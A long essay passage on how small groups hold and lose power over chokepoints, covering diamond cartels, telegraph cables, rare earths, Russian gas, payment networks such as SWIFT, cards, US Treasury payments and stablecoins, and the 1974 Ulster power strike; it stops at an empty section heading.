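Cecil Rhodes founded De Beers in 1888, and within a few years it controlled nearly all of South Africa's diamonds, which were then about 90% of the world's. New mines weakened it after 1902. Ernest Oppenheimer, who became chairman in 1929, rebuilt its position by buying other producers' diamonds and selling them along with De Beers' own through one organisation. For much of the twentieth century, about 80% of the world's rough diamonds went through that organisation.

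The organisation held about ten sales a year. It invited between 100 and 200 dealers and offered each a box of stones at a fixed price. A dealer who refused the box, or haggled too much, might not be invited again. Producers benefited from the arrangement because De Beers stockpiled stones when demand fell instead of cutting prices. Even the Soviet Union, which publicly condemned apartheid South Africa, sold through De Beers for decades.

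Leaving the De Beers cartel could be expensive. Zaire, a large producer of cheap industrial diamonds, began selling its own in 1981. The price of such stones then fell steeply, and dealers believed De Beers had released similar ones from its stockpile. Zaire rejoined the cartel in 1983.

In the 1990s several diamond producers stopped selling through De Beers and did not return. Russian diamonds reached the market through other channels, Australia's Argyle mine ended its contract in 1996, and new Canadian mines sold much of their output elsewhere. By the end of the decade De Beers had roughly 60–65% of the market and a stockpile worth nearly $5 billion. It was paying to keep prices high, and its rivals benefited without contributing. In 2000 it stopped trying to manage the whole market, which its shareholders had come to see as a bad use of their money.

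### Britain's cables

British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cable in the early 1890s. One businessman, John Pender, owned the largest group of these companies. Britain also dominated the trade in gutta-percha, the Malayan tree latex that insulated the cables, and had most of the ships that could lay them. Other countries used the British network because it went nearly everywhere and was usually reliable.

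In 1899, at the start of the Boer War, Britain began to censor telegrams to southern and eastern Africa. This affected French and German traffic as well as Boer traffic, and gave the French and German governments a strong argument for funding their own cables. Germany had a cable to New York, by way of the Azores, in 1900 and a second by 1904.

Early on 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war, the cable ship *Alert* cut five German cables in the English Channel. Officials had planned this years before. Germany turned to radio and to neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in a telegram that travelled over an American diplomatic line. British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. The two network effects that Farrell and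 Newman describe worked together in this case, because cutting the German lines had pushed German messages onto lines that Britain could monitor.

The cut-off lasted for the whole war, and Germany permanently lost most of its cables in the peace treaty. Shortwave radio later weakened Britain's hold. From 1926 Marconi's new stations could send messages across the world far more cheaply than cables could. By 1928 the cable companies were in serious trouble, and the British government arranged a merger of cable and radio firms to save them. American firms had meanwhile laid more cables of their own.

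### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are seventeen metals used in products such as strong magnets and polishing powders. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. On 7 September that year a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Around 21 September, traders reported that rare earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain on 24 September, and shipments resumed in November.

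Japan gave way within three days, but it is unclear how much the embargo contributed. China was also applying other pressure, including the detention of four Japanese men, and Japan had plenty of reasons to want the dispute over. Beijing denied any embargo. Researchers still disagree about how far China singled out Japan, because it had already cut its export quotas for all buyers by about 40% that summer.

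The effect on prices was much clearer. Several rare earths cost at least ten times as much by mid-2011 as they had in early 2010. Japanese firms found ways to use less, and Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Japan, the United States and the European Union also won a case at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped its quotas in 2015.

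Yet China kept the lever, because many new projects couldn't make money once prices fell again. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The surviving mines often sent their ore to China for refining, and since 2023 China has again been able to restrict mineral exports. Diversification made Japan less vulnerable to another embargo, but low Chinese prices protected China's position more than the embargo harmed it.

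### German gas in 2022

Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether they could manage without that gas. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Economists including Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick estimated in March that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its national income. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on models like theirs. Other forecasts of the loss ran as high as 12%.

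Russia's Gazprom then cut flows through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped them at the end of August. It blamed sanctions and broken equipment. The wholesale price of gas in Europe briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level.

Moll, Schularick and Georg Zachmann looked back at the episode in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany replaced much of the missing gas with imports from other countries and cut its gas use by about 20%. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Some firms bought ammonia abroad instead of making it from gas. Production fell heavily in the industries that use the most energy, but industry as a whole shrank only slightly, and the economy had only a mild recession.

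The economists' argument turns on the difference between very little substitution and none. Suppose gas makes up 1% of an economy's spending and the supply falls by 20%. If nothing could replace any gas at all, output would fall by 20% as well. If the elasticity of substitution is just 0.1, the usual formula gives

output = (0.01 × 0.8^(−9) + 0.99)^(−1/9) ≈ 0.993

of its former level, a fall of about 0.7%. A single glassworks may really have no alternative, but an economy contains many firms, and those that can do without gas leave more for those that can't.

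Moll and Schularick were assessing their own prediction, and conditions were easier than those they had assumed. The gas stopped in August rather than March, so Germany had the summer to fill its storage, and the winter was mild. The government also set aside up to €200 billion to soften the impact. Output in the energy-intensive industries had still not recovered two years later, but Germany came nowhere near a 12% loss.

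Russia got little in return. Germany went on arming Ukraine. Explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipelines in September 2022, so Russia could no longer easily offer to turn the gas back on. Gazprom lost money in 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

### Which explanations survive a counterexample?

A hold that lasts for decades depends mostly on what happens after the first shock of a trade cutoff, so the holder's ability to hurt others much more than itself at the start is not enough to explain it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates that first shock, before prices have moved, for each pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. Larger economies tended to have the advantage, mainly because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger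 economy. Size can't explain Denmark's hold, because Denmark was much smaller than the countries that paid it.

Groups that use a lever modestly tend to keep it longer. Denmark's high toll rates in the 1630s helped bring on a war, while its fixed rates after 1645 lasted for two centuries, which is close to a before-and-after test. The British cables are evidence against the pattern. Britain cut Germany off completely in 1914 without driving other users away, whereas its milder censorship in 1899 did drive users away. One likely reason is that the 1914 cuts hit a wartime enemy, while the censorship hit bystanders. How many users think they could be next may matter more than how hard the holder hits one of them. Modesty also didn't save the Danish toll, which ended shortly after Denmark reduced it in the 1840s.

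Ships kept paying the toll at Elsinore because avoiding it would have cost more. Rivals struggled to compete with Chinese rare earths because China's prices were lower than the cost of the alternatives. Texas is the exception. By the late 1950s Middle Eastern oil was much cheaper than Texan oil, but customers couldn't freely switch to it because the federal government limited imports from 1959.

The groups that held a lever for a long time also had partners who benefited. The Dutch got a predictable toll, small Texan producers got their exceptions, and diamond mines got steady prices. But partners stayed loyal only while they benefited. Argyle left De Beers when it thought it could do better alone. Denmark had powerful friends in the 1850s, including Russia and the London lenders to whom it had pledged the toll as security, but a country with almost no stake in the arrangement still ended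 it.

The remaining explanation is protection by a state. De Beers is the hardest case for it, because the US Justice Department pursued the company on and off from the 1940s, and in 2004 the company pleaded guilty to fixing the price of industrial diamonds. Throughout, it kept selling to Americans through dealers, and its mines and sales offices were in countries whose governments tolerated or supported it. In all four long holds, the government of the territory where the lever was located was either the holder or on the holder's side. State backing clearly isn't enough for a long hold, since China and Russia had it in full, but among these cases it is the only condition that every long holder met.

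### The holders nobody remembers

Historians have written about these few cases because they lasted or failed spectacularly, but most attempts did neither. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to limit supply or fix prices. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year or so and others survived for more than ten. Cheating broke up some of them, but new competitors and changing markets were bigger problems. These figures may also mislead, because researchers know mostly about cartels that were caught.

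A small group can also lose its hold very quickly. In 1979 the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt and their partners bought so much silver that its price rose from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50 by January 1980. The commodity exchange then restricted new purchases. By the end of March silver was below $11 and the Hunts couldn't pay their debts. They had a larger share of the available silver than Texas ever had of the world's oil, but the exchange could change the rules and had no reason to side with them.

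Comparing holders by how many years they lasted also makes the older ones look better than they should. Denmark kept its toll for four centuries partly because no good substitute for ships was invented in that time, while Britain's cables had only about sixty years before radio caught up. The most useful evidence therefore probably comes from comparing periods when the same holder behaved differently, such as Denmark before and after 1645 and Britain in 1899 and 1914. These comparisons don't depend on which holders became famous, but there are very few of them.

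## Who can cut off payments, and what can they not do with that power?

Each international payment passes through several institutions, all of which must cooperate for it to arrive. Someone who wants to stop it therefore needs only one of them to refuse. Payments have no single chokepoint like the English Channel, where one British ship cut Germany's cables in 1914.

### Two payments, step by step

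Suppose a hotel in Nairobi owes an Italian firm $50,000 for ovens.

1. The hotel tells its Kenyan bank to pay. The bank checks the hotel's balance and compares the names on the order with sanctions lists. It can refuse.
2. The Kenyan bank has no account at the Federal Reserve, so it keeps dollars at a bank in New York, called its correspondent bank. It sends the correspondent a message over SWIFT with instructions to pay. SWIFT doesn't judge individual payments, but it can disconnect the Kenyan bank altogether.
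3. The New York bank takes $50,000 from the Kenyan bank's balance. American law binds the New York bank, which can reject the payment, freeze the money or close the Kenyan bank's account.
4. The Italian firm's bank uses a different correspondent in New York. The first New York bank pays the second through Fedwire, the Fed's settlement system, which moves reserves from one bank's account to another's. The Fed can deny a bank an account.
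5. The second New York bank credits the Italian bank, which credits the oven maker. Either of them can refuse.

In each of these steps, the banks change the balances that they keep for each other, so no money crosses a border. SWIFT carries the instructions. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send instructions by phone or through a rival system, though more slowly and with more mistakes. If it loses its New York correspondent, however, it can't pay in dollars at all unless another bank lets it use an account in New York.

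Card payments have a different weak point, the card network. When someone buys a book in Paris with a Visa card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank or payment company (the acquirer). The acquirer passes it to Visa, and Visa passes it to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the payment within a second or two. The banks usually settle within a few days. The acquirer can drop the shop and the issuing bank can cancel the card, but Visa can shut out a whole bank, which disables every Visa card it has issued.

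### Who decides for SWIFT?

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. Its member banks elect 25 directors, and a group of central banks led by the National Bank of Belgium oversees it. These 25 people could formally vote to cut off a country, but they have tried hard to avoid such decisions. When campaigners and politicians wanted SWIFT to disconnect Russian and Israeli banks in 2014, it replied that it would not do so on its own authority, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It "Has No Authority" To Unplug Russia Or Israel*.

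SWIFT maintains that only governments and legislators can impose sanctions, and that it must follow EU regulations because it is a Belgian company. It disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 after the EU forbade it to serve them, and reconnected many of them in 2016 after the EU took them off its list. On 12 March 2022, again on EU orders, it disconnected seven Russian institutions and their Russian subsidiaries (SWIFT, 2022). It disconnected more Russian banks that June and in 2025.

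In November 2018, however, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks without an EU order. SWIFT calls this an "isolated event" and says it protected the stability of the financial system. The United States had just restored its sanctions on Iran, and American officials had warned SWIFT that it could face penalties. The EU opposed those sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them. So SWIFT's managers do have some discretion, but here they used it to give in to a government that could penalize SWIFT.

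### What the disconnections did

Shortly before the 2022 cut-off, the French finance minister Bruno Le Maire called removal from SWIFT a "financial nuclear weapon" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Iran is usually cited as evidence. FOW (2022), a trade publication, reported that the 2012 sanctions cost Iran almost half its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade. But in the same year the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Nobody has convincingly separated the effect of losing SWIFT from the effects of these other measures. Mark Dubowitz, who lobbied for a hard line on Iran, gave more specific evidence in an interview posted on Pundicity, where he said Iranian negotiators kept asking for the SWIFT ban to be among the first sanctions lifted.

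The cut-off of Russia was much less complete. European governments left Gazprombank connected so they could keep paying for gas, and Russia ran a record trade surplus in 2022. The same governments and their allies did more damage at the settlement step, by freezing roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In July 2025 the EU turned its ban on messaging services for certain Russian banks into a ban on all transactions with them, which suggests that stopping the messages hadn't been enough.

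### Why Russian cards kept working

Visa and Mastercard stopped processing card payments for a few Russian banks in March 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea. The interruption affected few people, but it frightened the Russian government into building a national card system. From 2015 this system processed every card payment inside Russia, including those made with Visa and Mastercard cards. Russian banks also began issuing a domestic card called Mir.

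On 28 February 2022 Mastercard said it had blocked several financial institutions because of sanctions orders, according to Banking Exchange's *SWIFT engages with global leaders to restrict Russian banks*. A week later Visa and Mastercard both suspended all business in Russia, which no sanctions order required. Russians abroad couldn't pay with their cards, and foreign visitors couldn't use theirs in Russia. But a Muscovite could still buy groceries with a Visa card, because Visa had already stopped handling payments within Russia. Russian banks kept the cards working after their expiry dates.

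The small cut-off in 2014 gave Russia a reason to prepare while Visa and Mastercard were still serving nearly everyone there normally. That preparation removed most of the domestic effect of the large cut-off in 2022.

Replacing the cards abroad was harder because Russia could order only its own shops and banks onto a new system. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned that they might face sanctions.

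### Judges without bank cards

Payment companies can also cut off individuals. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, for authorising an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Guillou can no longer use most credit cards (Euronews, 2026). His bank cancelled his Visa card, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. Heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that banks outside the United States closed some of his accounts and that he can't make payments in dollars.

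No European law required any of this. Beti Hohler, another judge at the court, told members of the European Parliament that the day after the United States sanctioned her, her bank of several decades said it was closing her account. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* calls such behaviour "over-enforcement". It makes commercial sense because one judge's account earns a bank very little, while losing its correspondent bank in New York could ruin it. The bank therefore drops the customer even when the risk is small. American officials can rely on foreign banks to do more than the law requires without asking them to.

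Guillou wants the EU to forbid European companies from complying with US sanctions. The EU tried this in 2018 with the sanctions on Iran, but most large companies left Iran anyway because they worried more about losing American business than about a fine in Europe.

So far the judges have not done what the United States wanted. Kimberly Prost and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, two more judges under sanctions, said the measures would not affect the court's work, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). Judges would probably say so in any case, but in October 2025 the court also rejected Israel's attempt to appeal the decision to keep the warrants in force. Nobody can tell yet whether lawyers will become less willing to take jobs at the court.

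In 2010, under pressure from American officials, payment companies also stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents (Stuster, 2021, *The New Network Literature*). WikiLeaks lost most of its income but kept publishing. It sued Visa's Icelandic partner, and in 2013 Iceland's supreme court ordered the company to process donations again.

### How often does harm produce obedience?

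The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, examined 115 uses of economic sanctions since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about 35%. Each case got two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A case could therefore succeed with two scores of 3, where the target partly gave in for reasons that included the sanctions.

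The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, which excluded ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge.

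Elliott replied that Pape gave sanctions credit only when they worked alone, although governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. That is a fair point about governments, but a payment company or an AI company has no army to combine sanctions with, so Pape's stricter count is probably the better guide to what either could achieve.

Both counts leave out some of the most effective uses, because when a threat works, as in Clayton and colleagues' model, the sender never imposes the sanction and the case may not enter the data. Success also varies with the size of the demand. Among the 204 cases in the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his co-authors counted about half of the attempts to win a modest policy change as successes, but only about three in ten of the attempts to change a regime.

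Iran shows why the two sides can disagree about the same case. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, three years after its banks lost access to SWIFT. By then Iranians had also elected a more conciliatory president, and the United States had stopped insisting that Iran give up all uranium enrichment. Hufbauer's scoring would probably count this as a success, while Pape could reasonably call it unclear. Russia is easier to score because it was still fighting in Ukraine more than three years after its banks lost access.

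### The search for another route

In 2015 China opened CIPS, its own system for payments in yuan. It handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, over 40% more than in 2023. CHIPS, a private American system that large banks use alongside Fedwire, clears as much in less than a month. Many banks that use CIPS still send their payment instructions over SWIFT. Russia has had its own messaging system since 2014, and about 150 foreign institutions had joined it by 2024. That November the US Treasury warned that others might face sanctions if they joined, and a new messaging system doesn't protect a bank that still needs an account in New York.

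Europe depends on American payment companies mainly for cards. International networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, process nearly two-thirds of card payments in the euro area, and 13 of the 20 countries that used the euro in 2025 had no national card network. A group of European banks launched Wero, a service for paying by phone, in 2024. In February 2026 the group agreed to link it with similar services in Italy, Spain, Portugal and the Nordic countries, which together have about 130 million users. The European Central Bank hopes to issue a digital euro in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law in time.

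The finance elasticity implies that even a modest rival could take away much of a dominant supplier's power, but only if people can use the rival in an emergency. Europe's earlier attempt failed because it didn't meet this condition. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

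Historians and political scientists disagree about whether American sanctions are driving this search. The historian Harold James blames their "overuse", but Stuster points out that a rising power like China would probably build such systems anyway. The Russian card system is the best evidence for James, since it followed a specific cut-off within months. CIPS is weaker evidence, because a country that wants foreigners to use its currency needs a way to settle payments in it.

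### Two men in the Treasury

Governments made the important decisions in most of these cases. In early 2025 a much smaller group gained access to the system the US government uses to pay its bills. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, handles about 88% of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. It pays pensions, tax refunds and salaries, and sends states their share of health spending.

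President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk led it in practice. Trump's order called for a team of at least four in every agency, but the Treasury team had two members, according to *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), a New York judge's later ruling. One was Thomas Krause, who kept his job as chief executive of a software company. The other was Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Musk's companies.

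The Treasury's most senior career official, David Lebryk, resisted giving the team access and lost his job, according to press reports cited in a letter from two senators, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then approved a plan to let the team study the payment systems from end to end. Officials said the plan was meant to find fraud, make the systems more efficient and help carry out the president's orders to pause some payments. *Brief for State Appellees* (Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers for the states that sued, describes a plan to reject payments that didn't match the president's priorities.

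Access to the system gave the two men less control than the headlines suggested, because the bureau's staff don't normally decide who should be paid. An agency such as the State Department sends the bureau a file that lists whom to pay and how much. The bureau checks the file and reports any problems, but the agency decides whether to certify it. If the agency does, the bureau processes the payments and passes them to the Federal Reserve.

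Krause had no account on the systems, but he could ask staff to open any of them while he watched "over the shoulder", which left no record of what he saw. Elez could view, copy and print payment data. He also received copies of the source code, which he could edit in a separate test environment, but he couldn't put his changes into the live systems.

In one serious exception, the bureau mistakenly gave Elez the power to create, change and delete data in the system that agencies use to certify payments. He had this access between 31 January and 1 February because of an access request that had been amended several times, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency. His account could have altered payment amounts, but the auditors found no sign that he used this power, and officials doubted that he knew he had it. The auditors also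 found that the bureau had fully applied only five of the 14 security controls they checked. Elez had emailed unencrypted payment data to another agency without permission.

He resigned on 6 February, a little over two weeks after he started, and the bureau removed his access the same day. The audit's dates show that he could see payment data for about a week, although the senators' letter says the improper access lasted more than a year.

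### What they stopped, and how the courts responded

The team did help build a way of intercepting payments. Staff copied incoming files that contained any of four account codes linked to foreign aid, and the State Department reviewed them. Elez helped automate the search. The process flagged four files on 7 February, and the State Department let them all through the same day. It flagged a fifth on 10 February, and the State Department asked the bureau not to pay it. Vargas's ruling, issued on 21 February, mentions no others.

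Yet the administration stopped a great deal of foreign aid that winter, mostly earlier in the process, by having agencies hold back payments or cancel contracts. The State Department had already decided on 27 January to review files from USAID, the foreign aid agency, before they reached the Treasury, which made the team's first plan to intercept them unnecessary. A president who can instruct the agencies doesn't need the Treasury's software to stop a payment. The software would matter more to someone who couldn't give the agencies orders, or who wanted to overrule an agency that had certified a payment.

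Nineteen states sued on 7 February. A judge restricted the DOGE team's access the next day, and on 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the team from systems containing sensitive data until its members had been properly vetted and trained. But she refused to bar the team from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the exposure of their bank details. By the end of May she had given four new team members access, after the Treasury showed that it had vetted and trained them.

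The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the opposite conclusion in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). It ruled for the Treasury because the team members were formally Treasury employees, so sharing data with them was an internal matter and not a final decision that the plaintiffs could challenge under the law they relied on. The government's appeal against Vargas's order was still pending in March 2026, when the states argued that it no longer mattered because DOGE had disbanded the previous November.

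The courts did more to protect the payments themselves in a separate case. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld an order against a government-wide spending freeze, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). Together, the rulings left a president free to put a small team of trained loyalists next to the payment system, but not to stop spending across the government at will.

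### How few people can hold a payment lever?

Krause and Elez depended on a president's order, whereas stablecoin issuers come closer to holding a payment lever themselves. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. People can hold it without a bank account, which is one reason migrants, traders and lately some AI agents pay with it.

Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, had about 100 employees in 2024 and planned to double that number. About $137 billion of USDT was in circulation at the end of that year, or around $1 billion per employee. Circle, which issues the second largest, USDC, had about 900 employees and $44 billion in circulation. By the end of 2025, circulation had grown to roughly $186 billion for USDT and $75 billion for USDC.

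Each token is an entry in a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. But the issuer's authorised staff can freeze an address by adding it to a list inside the program, which then rejects any transfer from that address. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue new ones to somebody else.

Circle and Tether both used this power after hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Circle froze $823 million and Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT, which cut the estimated loss to between $3 billion and $4 billion (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*). The freezes took only hours, and some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*).

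Getting frozen money back can require bargaining. CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a Tether lawyer quoted a 20% fee for replacing USDT frozen after a hack in 2020. A regulator would soon question a bank that tried to charge a robbed customer such a fee.

Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, a company may issue stablecoins in the United States only if it is technically able to seize, freeze or destroy them. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would also require issuers to block transactions that break the law, and to obey court orders even when the tokens have passed to people who were never their customers. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 because no agency had issued a final rule by August 2026, according to Wüst's *Stablecoin Compliance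 Requirements Under the GENIUS Act* (2026). Tether is based in El Salvador, but the Act bars American exchanges from offering a foreign stablecoin whose issuer won't obey such court orders.

This leaves a few Tether employees able to cut off payments and gives courts and sanctions officials a growing say in when they do. Tether also keeps much of its reserve in US government debt, which American firms hold for it. If the company defied the US government, officials could freeze the assets that keep a USDT worth a dollar.

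Stablecoin users can escape a freeze more easily than bank customers can. A thief who expects one can swap USDT for bitcoin in a few minutes, and bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it. This helps explain why even a very fast response recovered less than half of what the Binance hackers took.

### Four tests for payment levers

| Lever | Settings | Who can work it | How soon users can substitute | Who can take it back |
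|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | A bank is connected or not | 25 directors, usually on orders from EU governments | Days for a poor substitute, years for a good one | EU governments and courts |
| Dollar accounts in New York | A name is on the US sanctions list or not | The president and a Treasury office | Years, and only in part | Congress, US courts, a later president |
| Card networks | A bank is admitted or not | Executives of Visa or Mastercard | Years at home, longer abroad | Governments and courts where the network operates |
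| US federal payments | A payment file goes through or not | Agency heads and the Treasury secretary | No substitute for most recipients | Courts, Congress, a later president |
| Stablecoins | An address is frozen or not | A few employees of the issuer | Minutes, if they act before the freeze | Governments with power over the issuer or its reserves |

All five levers have very few settings, so the other columns show more of the differences between them. Stablecoins take the fewest people to control, but their users can leave the fastest. Dollar accounts are the hardest to replace, and the people who control them answer to an elected government.

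A small faction would find it hard to capture SWIFT, even though it has only 25 directors. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so the faction would have to win them all over or frighten the directors, as the United States did in 2018. American sanctions are easier to redirect, because a president can usually add a name under existing emergency powers without a vote in Congress, which is how International Criminal Court judges lost their payment cards.

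Companies and governments also differ in who can order them to reverse a cutoff. A court can order Visa's partner to serve a customer again, and a regulator can give a stablecoin issuer the same order. Nobody outside the United States can order the US Treasury to take a name off its sanctions list. A foreigner on the list can ask the Treasury to reconsider, sue in an American court, or wait for a new president who might remove the name.

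## Can a small group hold an electricity grid?

An electricity grid is easy to interrupt and hard to run because it stores very little electricity. Power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it.

### Why supply and demand must match

In most large power stations, a heavy rotor spins in step with the rest of the grid. When customers use more electricity than the stations are producing, the rotors' energy makes up the difference, and they slow down. This lowers the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe. Too much supply raises it. Britain's grid operator has to keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 and normally aims for within 0.2, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*. Outside a safe range, machines disconnect to prevent damage, and this can make the imbalance worse.

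The rotors' energy is proportional to the square of the frequency. If they hold energy E and supply falls short by P, the frequency f therefore starts to drop at a rate of

f × P / (2E)

A grid supplying 30 gigawatts might have enough energy in its rotors to meet that demand for four seconds, or 120 gigawatt-seconds. If a 1.5-gigawatt power station fails, the frequency, normally 50 hertz, starts falling at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 120), or about 0.3 hertz per second. It would leave the permitted range in less than two seconds. No person can react that fast, so batteries and other power stations respond automatically, and the control room then arranges replacements.

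NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that engineers in the British control room decide who provides electricity at any given time, under a licence from the energy regulator. They can tell generators to produce more or less, and ask large customers to change their demand. In a severe shortage, they can also order local network companies to disconnect neighbourhoods in turn. If the frequency falls too far, equipment disconnects customers automatically. About 1.1 million British customers lost power this way on 9 August 2019 and had it back within an hour.

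Control room operators can black out a district with one instruction, but keeping the grid running takes constant decisions about hundreds of power stations. It also takes staff at those stations who are willing to work.

### The strike of May 1974

Northern Ireland had about 1.5 million people in 1974, roughly two-thirds of them Protestants. Most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who hoped for a united Ireland. On 1 January a new Executive, led by the Unionist Brian Faulkner, took over many powers from London. Its voting members were six Unionists, four nationalists and one member of the Alliance Party. The Sunningdale Agreement, reached the month before, also promised a Council of Ireland made up of northern and southern ministers, which many unionists feared would lead to a united Ireland. In February's British general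 election, opponents of the agreement won 51% of Northern Ireland's votes and 11 of its 12 seats, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

Anderson (1994), in *Fourteen May Days*, describes the Ulster Workers' Council as an informal committee with about a dozen people at its last meeting before the strike. They included Harry Murray, a shop steward at the Belfast shipyard, and Billy Kelly, a power worker. They took encouragement from British miners, who had recently cut electricity supplies enough to put industry on a three-day week and bring on an election.

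On 14 May Northern Ireland's Assembly rejected a motion condemning the new arrangements, and Murray announced a strike. The next morning most people went to work, even at Murray's own shipyard. But by lunchtime power workers had cut the electricity supply to 60% of normal, and factories without power sent their workers home. Anderson calls this a lock-out rather than a strike.

Northern Ireland was using about 725 megawatts, and the power station workers planned to supply 400 at first. One of their political allies told the Assembly that John Hume, the minister responsible for electricity, would have to decide who went without. Industry used at most a third of the supply, so Hume couldn't protect homes and hospitals by closing factories alone. By the end of the strike, many Protestants blamed the Executive for the damage.

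Neither Murray nor Andy Tyrie, who led the Ulster Defence Association, thought that power cuts alone would bring down the Executive. Tyrie's paramilitary group, which had about 6,000 members, worked with other groups to block roads and frighten people away from work. In one town, men shot dead a Catholic pub owner and his brother after the pub had stayed open, according to Hansard (1974).

The power workers were far fewer. The most important station was Ballylumford, which in 1977 had 450 workers and made two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, according to Moloney and Pollak's *Paisley* (1986). If its workforce was about the same size in 1974, it had one worker for about every 3,300 people in Northern Ireland. Moloney and Pollak think Kelly ensured the strike's success when he won these workers over.

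### Why the army couldn't take over

Britain had about 16,500 troops in Northern Ireland, but according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, the Executive learned on 18 May that the army couldn't operate the power stations on its own. Merlyn Rees, the British minister for Northern Ireland, later told Parliament that servicemen could keep only limited services going, and in some areas needed help from managers, who didn't give it. Military technicians in England also needed notice before they could deploy. One historian blamed the defence secretary for this delay, but *'We couldn't do a Prague'* (Aveyard, 2015) cites letters showing that the right people were hard to assemble.

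About 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh, a power station near Derry, were still turning up for work, most of them Catholics. But according to the Executive's minutes, which Phoenix reports in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, Hume had heard that Ballylumford would shut down completely if he let them work. The strikers could therefore use Ballylumford to limit what Coolkeeragh produced.

On 21 May Hume told the Northern Ireland Assembly (1974) that the grid could collapse at any moment. It was running in two separate parts, and the western part depended on a single generator with mechanical trouble. He thanked the electricity service's managers and control engineers for working day and night to share out the supply fairly. The Executive still had its control room, but the engineers could distribute only what the power stations produced, which had fallen to about a third of normal.

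The next day the Executive offered to postpone parts of the Sunningdale Agreement, but the strike leaders refused. On 25 May the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, accused the strikers on television of "sponging" on Britain. Many other Protestants felt insulted, and some wore small sponges in their lapels. Two days later the army took over 21 petrol stations. The Ulster Workers' Council replied that Ballylumford would close at midnight and that soldiers would have to supply everything, including bread and milk. A total blackout would have stopped the pumps at all water and sewage plants, according to Time's *The Protestants Strike for Power*.

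Faulkner wanted to appoint a mediator to negotiate with the strikers. Rees refused, and on 28 May, the fourteenth day of the strike, Faulkner and the other Unionist ministers resigned. The Executive couldn't continue without them.

### A veto but not a government

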